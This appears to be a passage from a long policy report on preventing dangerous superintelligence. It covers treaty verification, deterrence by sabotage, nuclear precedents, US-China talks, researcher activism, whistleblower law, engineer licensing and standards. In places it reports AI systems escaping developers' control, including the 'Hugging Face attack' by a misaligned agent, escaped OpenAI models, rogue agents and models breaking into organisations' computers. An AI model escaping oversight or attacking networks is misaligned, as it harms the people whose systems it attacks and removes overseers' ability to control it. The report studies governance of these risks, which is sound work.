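Algorithms sometimes improve in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A jump like that could leave the authority little time to adjust its limits.

The draft would therefore also require members to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

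The restriction on algorithmic research is the least convincing part of the plan. Electricity use doesn't reveal new ideas, and banned research may look much like permitted research. Tracking human experts will also become less effective as AI systems do more of the work. The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments developed new training methods with one chip each. But an imperfect restriction could still help. If it cut the rate of improvement from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the 16-chip limit would last almost seven years before it had to fall to one chip.

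### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later joined Meta. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a system that could dominate it, and that the threat of sabotage should deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

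A state would start by spying on its rival's projects. It could then covertly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes before. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed around a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges in about 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. These cases also show the limits of sabotage. Iran replaced the centrifuges and later installed many more. After the bombing, it suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so outsiders knew less about its uranium than before.

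Deterrence may be weaker for superintelligence because the prize is so large. Suppose a government thinks success would be worth ten times what it would lose if rivals wrecked its project. If p is the chance that they do, the attempt looks worthwhile as long as 10 × (1 − p) is greater than p. To deter the government, rivals would need more than about a 91% chance of finding the project and stopping it in time.

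They would also have to know when to strike. AI improves gradually, and no event as obvious as a nuclear test separates an ordinary new model from a bid for dominance. A government could attack too early and start a war, or wait for proof and act too late. A treaty with inspectors would make both mistakes less likely. The Scher draft also allows disruption as a last resort, but members would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation.

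### What nuclear safeguards achieved

The IAEA began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Treaty members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors count the material, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They aim to notice if 8 kilograms of plutonium goes missing, which is roughly enough for one bomb.

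In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Safeguards only partly explain this, because American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. The agency did help South Africa show that it had given up its weapons. South Africa had secretly built six and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and inspectors then checked its records and materials.

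The failures were of different kinds. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the agency drew up a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium in 1992, but nobody managed to stop the programme, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

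Miotti finds this history encouraging because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But people can survive the spread of nuclear weapons as long as deterrence still works. If building a misaligned superintelligence is enough to cause the catastrophe, the relevant precedent is how many countries have built nuclear weapons, and ten have, including South Africa. An authority with the IAEA's record would delay the danger and reduce the number of projects, but it would not prevent the catastrophe.

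A ban on superintelligence would have two advantages over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would apply to every country, whereas the treaty let five keep their nuclear weapons, which other members have always resented. Violations should also be easier to detect, because a frontier data centre can use as much power as a small city, while nuclear inspectors had to find quantities of plutonium that fit in a suitcase. However, detection could become harder over time, because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by about two-thirds each year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen at a similar rate.

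### Where diplomacy stands

Barrett is doubtful about treaties for weakest-link problems because any country may decline to join. That doubt applies strongly here because the two countries that matter most have promised each other very little.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not say who would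 staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

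None of these promises limits what anyone may train. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Chinese calls for cooperation are friendlier, but they commit China to little while no treaty is under discussion.

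The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later, in 1972. Scher and colleagues likewise want countries to begin with transparency and measures that build trust. The nuclear precedent suggests that this can work, although it may take years.

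Smaller states have asked for more. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stubb's office said that 22 leaders from 20 countries, including the Netherlands, supported it at the launch (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The leaders want compulsory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but would leave this open so that nobody rejected the idea just because the UN was involved. The leaders do not ask anyone to slow down, and neither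 the United States nor China signed the call.

The UN already has a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence but can't inspect a laboratory or bind a state. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI's risks is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

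The panel devoted its first brief on a specific subject, in September, to the Hugging Face attack. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the panel's view that the incident gives no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* concludes that AI safety is a matter of collective security, since a failure in one system can spread across borders. A shared scientific assessment could make a treaty easier to negotiate, because Chinese and American officials would not have to rely on each other's experts. But governments that accept the panel's findings may still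 decide that falling behind is the greater danger.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger, and think that a joint American and Chinese coalition could then persuade or pressure nearly every other state. Their claim about the coalition is the more convincing one, given how much influence the two countries have over trade, security and access to chips. Their claim about political will is less convincing because the attack on Hugging Face was a vivid warning, and both governments responded with talks but kept racing.

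### Tyranny and delay

An authority strong enough to stop superintelligence might also be strong enough to oppress people. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people more power than anyone has ever had. This reply fits slightly oddly with their own expectation that the first superintelligence will be misaligned, but it is a good answer to anyone who expects alignment to succeed.

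The danger of tyranny also depends on how much the authority has to watch. Inspecting a few hundred data centres would threaten most people's freedom much less than Bostrom's cameras and microphones would. But better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous system, which would push the authority towards surveillance of the kind Bostrom describes. Anyone who fears a surveillance state therefore has some reason to support the research limits, and to want an agreement while chips are still easy to count.

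Countries outside the council would also complain that two rival powers could check each other but might agree to keep everyone else out of a profitable technology. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, in Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, wants countries without frontier laboratories to have a formal voice, since they may bear a disproportionate share of the harm. He favours common UN standards for testing and incident reports over a world regulator. His approach would be fairer, but a body that needed broad agreement would be slower to confront a violator. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

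Speed may be the hardest problem. Twenty-four years passed between Baruch's proposal and the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately. It was meant to stop AI development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. After that point, they say, inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which would be far more invasive. Amodei says AI systems are now helping to build their successors, so the draft may already need revising.

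Governments can act before a treaty is complete. The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline with a letter. The American and Chinese governments could each order their developers to stop on the same day, then negotiate the rest of a treaty, although each would want some proof that the other had complied.

### Whether anything else could work

A global authority could clearly help if states agreed to one and it did its job. The claim that nothing else can prevent a catastrophe is much stronger. Miotti makes it when he calls an international prohibition "the only solution", and Scher and colleagues come close. The claim is true only if any developer anywhere could cause an irreversible catastrophe, nobody else's precautions or defences could be enough to prevent it, and no smaller agreement could last until superintelligence is safe to build.

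Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the two governments could do most of what is needed without a worldwide authority. If alignment takes decades, their agreement would only postpone the danger unless they extended it to everyone else. The dispute over whether a global authority is necessary is therefore largely about how hard alignment is.

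People who are unsure about this have good reason to want the smaller agreement first. It would gain time in either case, and it would train some of the inspectors and develop some of the procedures a worldwide treaty would need.

Even if a global authority is necessary, it would not be sufficient. Its inspectors would need engineers to design checks that a laboratory can't fool, chip makers to keep honest records, and researchers to report colleagues who break the rules. Without this help, even an authority with every legal power could easily miss a secret project.

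## What can scientists, engineers and other professions do?

Scientists' training, the habits of their laboratories and the rules they set themselves all affect what they build. Sundaram therefore rejects the idea, which most people hold, that the only ways to deal with dangerous science are to leave scientists alone or to have an authority decide in advance what they may study.

Sundaram's research on amateur biologists illustrates how scientists can govern themselves. Many community laboratories interview applicants, make them work in pairs or groups, and require them to accept a code of ethics, although outsiders often picture amateurs as loners beyond anyone's control. An amateur who dislikes these rules can still work at home. Sundaram also accepts that scientists have less room to govern themselves under a regime that insists on a particular technology.

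Frontier AI researchers work under strong commercial and national pressure to go faster. They can resist this pressure by persuading officials or by threatening to stop working.

### How experts persuade governments

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share knowledge, beliefs about cause and effect, and a policy aim. When officials can't judge a technical danger themselves, such a network can shape what they believe about it.

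Nuclear scientists are the best-known example of a profession trying to reduce the risk from a technology. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on nuclear war in 1955, and from 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash Conferences. Russell wanted a world government, but Pugwash became a loose network of national groups with different methods and funding.

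In the 1960s, American experts argued at the Pugwash conferences and elsewhere that missile defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument in 1967, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Both governments also wanted to save money, so the experts' argument wasn't the only reason for the treaty, but *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites it as a case where experts played a key role.

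Belfield takes from earlier research five conditions that help experts persuade governments:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
- Good data exist, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions.
- They act early, or on technical details.
- They are credible, and more united than their opponents.

He thought AI researchers largely met these conditions in 2020, though he expected their influence to shrink as the issue became less new and more political.

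Independent experts may reach the same officials as their opponents and still fail to get the policies they want. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed forums on AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain that technology executives got extraordinary access and that the resulting report emphasised funding over guardrails. They partly blame the secrecy, which is plausible, but Congress also fails to pass many bills it debates in public.

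### What scarce workers can demand

Workers have bargaining power when a refusal to agree would cost their employer a lot and they can bear the cost to themselves. AI researchers had plenty of it when Belfield wrote, because companies struggled to replace them. Estimates of the world's supply ran from about 22,000 people to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. His cases include these from 2018:

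| What researchers and staff did | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 researchers boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project | The university soon said it would not work on such weapons |
| About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, an AI contract with the US military | Google did not renew the contract |
| 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment | The walkout helped to end forced arbitration for full-time staff |
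| Staff at several technology companies protested against work for US immigration agencies | No clear success |

Belfield thought that whether this continued would depend on whether demand for AI skills continued to exceed supply and whether the researchers stayed united. He also saw weaknesses in their position, including non-disclosure agreements and the lack of unions.

Demand for AI skills did exceed supply for some years, and OpenAI's staff showed how much power that gave them. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. But they used their power to defeat a board that was supposed to put humanity's interests above the company's. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. Staff with scarce skills won't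 necessarily use their power to make a developer more cautious, and owning its shares gives them a reason not to.

The victory over Project Maven also did not last. Other contractors took on the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. After Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the Pentagon in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI. Their employers were negotiating a similar arrangement, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories accused officials of dividing the companies, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Belfield hoped for this kind of unity among staff, who need it because a refusal at one company achieves little if a rival accepts the contract.

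Belfield worried that universities would train enough new researchers to weaken the bargaining power of existing ones. Automation is now the greater threat to that power. Anthropic's agents already do some alignment research far more cheaply than people can. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a walkout will no longer stop a training run. Researchers' bargaining power may therefore peak well before the most dangerous systems exist.

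### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Geneticists are the standard example of scientists restraining themselves. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA molecules from different sources, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy such recombinant DNA. Biologists who heard about this work at a conference in 1973 warned the US National Academies that it might be hazardous. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus would escape and infect people.

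In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. Nobody had been harmed, and the biologists thought direct harm unlikely. As far as anyone can tell, everybody complied, although Berg had warned that complying might mean abandoning worthwhile research.

The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. After three days the participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories, along with bacteria and carrier DNA that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed to keep deferring some experiments, such as those using DNA from dangerous pathogens.

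The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in June 1976. An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its funding. Other countries adopted similar rules. The Institutes relaxed theirs over the following years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Sundaram quotes the historian Charles Weiner's complaint that they treated the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The choice of participants made this more likely, since about 150 molecular biologists attended but only a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. Some critics suspected the biologists of trying to head off stricter regulation. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to engineer deadlier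 germs, and nothing agreed at the conference restrained it.

Asilomar shows that competing scientists can stop work that worries them, at least for seven months. It is much weaker evidence that they can prevent a catastrophe, because the experiments turned out to be fairly safe and the most dangerous project of the period continued. Physicists had failed at a similar effort in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their results on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and German physicists soon alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb.

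It helped the biologists that few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and similarly few companies can train a frontier AI model today. But the biologists depended on public grants, so a funder could enforce what they agreed. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, most of whom want faster progress. The commercial stakes were also low in 1975, a year before Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique. Berg later pointed out that most of the scientists involved worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists now work for companies.

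The biologists could also agree on a practical safeguard, a weakened bacterium. Nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence.

AI researchers held their own Asilomar conference in January 2017 and produced 23 principles, which several thousand of them signed. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both signed, but their companies now compete in the race that the principle was meant to prevent, and no funder could punish them for it.

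### Two statements in July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports their warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They wanted governments and industry to start building institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people instead of replacing them. Their proposal is mainly relevant to the gradual loss of human influence, and much less to a sudden loss of control.

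Görgen objects that the statement treats the world as one economy, although companies in two countries receive most of the gains. He also points out that most signatories belong to American and European institutions, and that the statement gives nobody a specific duty. The last objection is the most damaging, because an official can agree with every sentence and do nothing. Meanwhile, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had been publishing detailed plans for the missing institutions. If experts leave the details to others, companies may design the institutions that regulate them.

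Two weeks later, employees of the frontier developers made a more specific request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and could lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324.

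The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

The letter's modest request helps explain why so many people signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises the organisers for asking only for the ability to slow down later and for not spelling out the full danger. People could therefore sign while disagreeing about almost everything else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a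 panicked reaction. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown.

The signatories were not bargaining with their employers either. None of them threatened in the letter to stop work, and a chief executive who signs alongside his staff is under little pressure from them. The letter is more useful as a source of what John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works elsewhere, called "common knowledge". If each company's researchers know that their rivals are worried too, an agreement to slow down looks less naive, though the companies would still have to reach one.

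The letter's effect is hard to measure. On the day it appeared, Altman said in a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development, but he was responding to the escape of OpenAI's models, which the company had disclosed the week before. The letter was addressed to the US government, which has since rejected global regulation.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked previously, of "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to consider using the moment to demand different conditions, according to a translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. The announcement drew more than 100 million views within days.

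Coxon gave up money to leave, which probably made people more willing to believe him. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that his Anthropic shares would have started to vest two months later, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so his warning was about where the industry was heading.

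The clearest effect of the resignation was Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He made the admission in a reply that said Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), so the resignation almost certainly prompted it.

The effect of Coxon's resignation on Congress is less certain. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes legislators' alarm that week. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill, after a decade of other efforts had failed. But Common Dreams dates two of the most prominent AI bills to 23 July and 3 September, before Coxon resigned. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill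 switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a week after he left, Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. The Speaker then sent the House home to campaign. Coxon drew a great deal of attention to the subject, but no federal law came of it that autumn.

Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days after the resignation. The Hugging Face attack and faster AI progress worried both men and may have prompted both the resignation and the essay, so the resignation did not necessarily influence Amodei.

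The link with New York is firmer. City Council speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, where she was promoting a package of AI bills. He told the council that a proposed "kill switch" might help in the short term but that developers needed to slow down, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. In November, more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll can't show whether they were thinking of Coxon or of construction near their homes.

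### Staying, leaving and being replaced

Before resigning from Anthropic, Coxon told his managers about his concerns and considered moving to safety work, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He decided that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race". The obvious objection to resigning is that Anthropic can hire somebody less worried, while Coxon loses any chance to change the company from inside.

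An AI laboratory loses little labour when one researcher leaves. If she does a thousandth of the laboratory's work and her replacement is 90% as good, her departure slows it by 0.01%. A hundred such departures would slow it by only 1%. Individuals who leave therefore have to influence the risk through what they say afterwards, or by persuading many others to go with them.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the most encouraging precedent. He left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb, and the project went ahead without him. He then helped to found the Pugwash conferences, led the organization for many years, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with it. He had far more influence outside the project than he could have had inside, but it took decades. AI researchers may not have that long. Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, fears that AI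 could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

People who stay can study unreleased models and object to particular decisions. Hubinger's admission carried weight because he was still at the company. However, managers have more reason to listen to objections from someone they think might leave, and if everyone who is worried leaves, nobody will be there to object.

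The choice therefore depends on the job. A researcher whose work mainly makes models more capable probably does more good by leaving publicly than by staying. The case for staying is much stronger for an alignment researcher who has access that no outsider has, provided she can still speak out. Resignations also get less attention as they become common. Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over safety, and later resignations will probably not get 100 million views.

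### Whistleblower protection

Speaking out can cost employees money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking developers to give up such agreements and accept open criticism. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, The Hill reported.

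American law gives little protection to AI company employees who warn about dangerous systems. Most whistleblower laws cover people who report illegal conduct, but building a dangerous AI system is often legal. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI engineer who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government agency.

A 2025 California law protects some warnings about catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final version covers staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so it probably would not have covered Coxon, who trained models.

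Senator Chuck Grassley's broader federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress passed its main protections for financial whistleblowers only after Enron collapsed and after the 2008 crisis, but it should protect AI whistleblowers before superintelligence causes a comparable disaster.

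Companies have legitimate secrets, since a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, so reports to managers and officials should be protected more strongly than posts on social media. But employees have to trust that protection. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. At the New York hearing, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she did not know whether that was why they were fired, and that the company had strong policies against retaliation (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*).

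Better whistleblower protection would help governments more than it would help the public directly. Officials could learn about a dangerous project from the people running it, but they would still need the power and the will to stop it.

### A licence for AI engineers

An employee can refuse to work on a dangerous training run and report it, but her employer can give the work to somebody else. Doctors are harder to replace because the law requires a licence to practise medicine, and a medical board can revoke the licence of a doctor who breaks its rules.

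In February 2006 a federal judge required California to involve licensed medical professionals in executing Michael Morales. Two anaesthetists withdrew on ethical grounds, and the state called off the execution because it could not find a substitute in time. California has executed nobody since, though lawsuits and a governor's moratorium explain much of that. States without such a requirement continued to execute prisoners. The anaesthetists had so much influence because the court had ruled that the execution could not proceed without medical professionals.

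A legislature could require a licensed engineer to approve every AI training run above a compute threshold, much as one approves the plans for a bridge. If the engineer refused, any replacement would have to follow the same professional code and could lose their career for breaking it.

Software engineers have shown little interest in licences. The United States introduced a national licensing exam for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after fewer than 100 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, opposed licensing in 1999, partly because the field lacked an agreed body of knowledge to test. The association has a code of ethics and can expel members, but expelled members can keep working.

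The lack of agreed knowledge is an even bigger problem for superintelligence, because no exam can test whether an engineer knows how to align it if nobody does. A professional code could still forbid conduct that is plainly wrong, such as hiding bad test results or switching off a monitoring system. Somebody would have to write these duties, because Sundaram observes that most scientific codes cover matters within the discipline, such as plagiarism and research participants' consent.

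Professions can also give in to a powerful client. In 2015 an independent review found that officials of the American Psychological Association had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the association's ethics rules from constraining military interrogations. A board that licensed AI engineers would face similar pressure from a government that believed it was in an AI race. A developer might also move its training to a country that did not require licences.

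Licences would give engineers influence that, unlike ordinary bargaining power, doesn't depend on scarce skills. Even if AI systems did all the research, the law could still require a human engineer's signature. The engineer would need to understand the system well enough to know when to refuse to sign.

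## What can standards bodies, auditors and insurers do?

Technical standards give auditors, insurers and the engineers who approve training runs something to check those runs against. A standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something. Most standards are voluntary, and the bodies that publish them can't fine anybody, but companies follow many of them because ignoring them becomes expensive.

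### How a voluntary standard gains force

Experts usually draft a standard first. Customers and insurers then ask companies to meet it, courts treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and legislators may eventually refer to the standard in law.

Steam boilers followed a similar path, although the insurers came first. Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century. In 1866 businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, set up a company that insured boilers and sent inspectors to examine them, so owners who wanted insurance had to satisfy the inspectors. American mechanical engineers published a code for building boilers in 1915. The code was voluntary at first, but most US states have since written it into law.

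Courts can add pressure before legislators do, because a developer that had ignored a recognised standard would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. But following industry custom isn't always a defence. In 1928 two American tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Few tug owners provided radios that would have picked up the weather warnings, but in 1932 an appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. AI developers therefore can't fully protect themselves by agreeing on a weak standard.

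Boiler engineers learned from thousands of explosions, but people writing a standard for superintelligence may have to get it right without that kind of experience.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act relies on a voluntary code of practice to detail how developers should assess and reduce systemic risks.

Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments joined the process, which began on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts and revised them in response to comments. They missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 and published the final code on 10 July, about three weeks before the legal duties took effect.

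A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, test its models, report serious incidents and bring in independent evaluators. It can skip the evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searches and can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they are obeying the Act, while other companies have to find another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

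In less than a year, a group of mostly academic experts wrote the document that several frontier developers now use to comply with an enforceable law. That is a lot of influence for people who neither build models nor govern a state. The code still lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as the developer explains why.

Work on the formal European standards has gone much worse. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act by April 2025. Their joint committee missed the deadline, and the first of the standards reached public comment only in October 2025. The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, from August 2026. It has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because companies would have had no standards to follow. The delay shows that a slow standards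 committee can hold up a law, though these standards mostly concern particular uses of AI and would do little about the training of a superintelligence.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Many AI companies advertise that they meet ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. To get a certificate, a company hires an auditor to check whether it has an AI policy, makes particular people responsible, assesses risks, keeps records, reviews its own work and corrects mistakes. These are good habits, and a hospital choosing software may reasonably ask for the certificate.

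An auditor certifying a company under ISO 42001 examines its procedures and doesn't test its models for dangerous abilities or deception, so the certificate is not evidence that a frontier model is safe. The standard also sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and its models broke into real organisations' computers the following year. The auditor may have done a good job, because a company can follow all its procedures and still train a dangerous model if none of them would detect the danger.

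A more useful standard would state which test results make a model too dangerous to release or to train further. Experts could probably write one now for some abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks. They can't yet write one for superintelligence, because nobody knows which tests would show that people could control it.

### Checking and stopping

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it, but someone else has to decide to stop. *Who Can Say No?* bases its argument on this difference. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to do so. By this definition, an outsider who can only warn, audit or publish a report has no control.

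The paper wants every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the organisation can refuse, and who is accountable for a decision to go ahead?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens if AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them?

An adequate answer would include a named person, a date, a number, and a way of stopping that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has).

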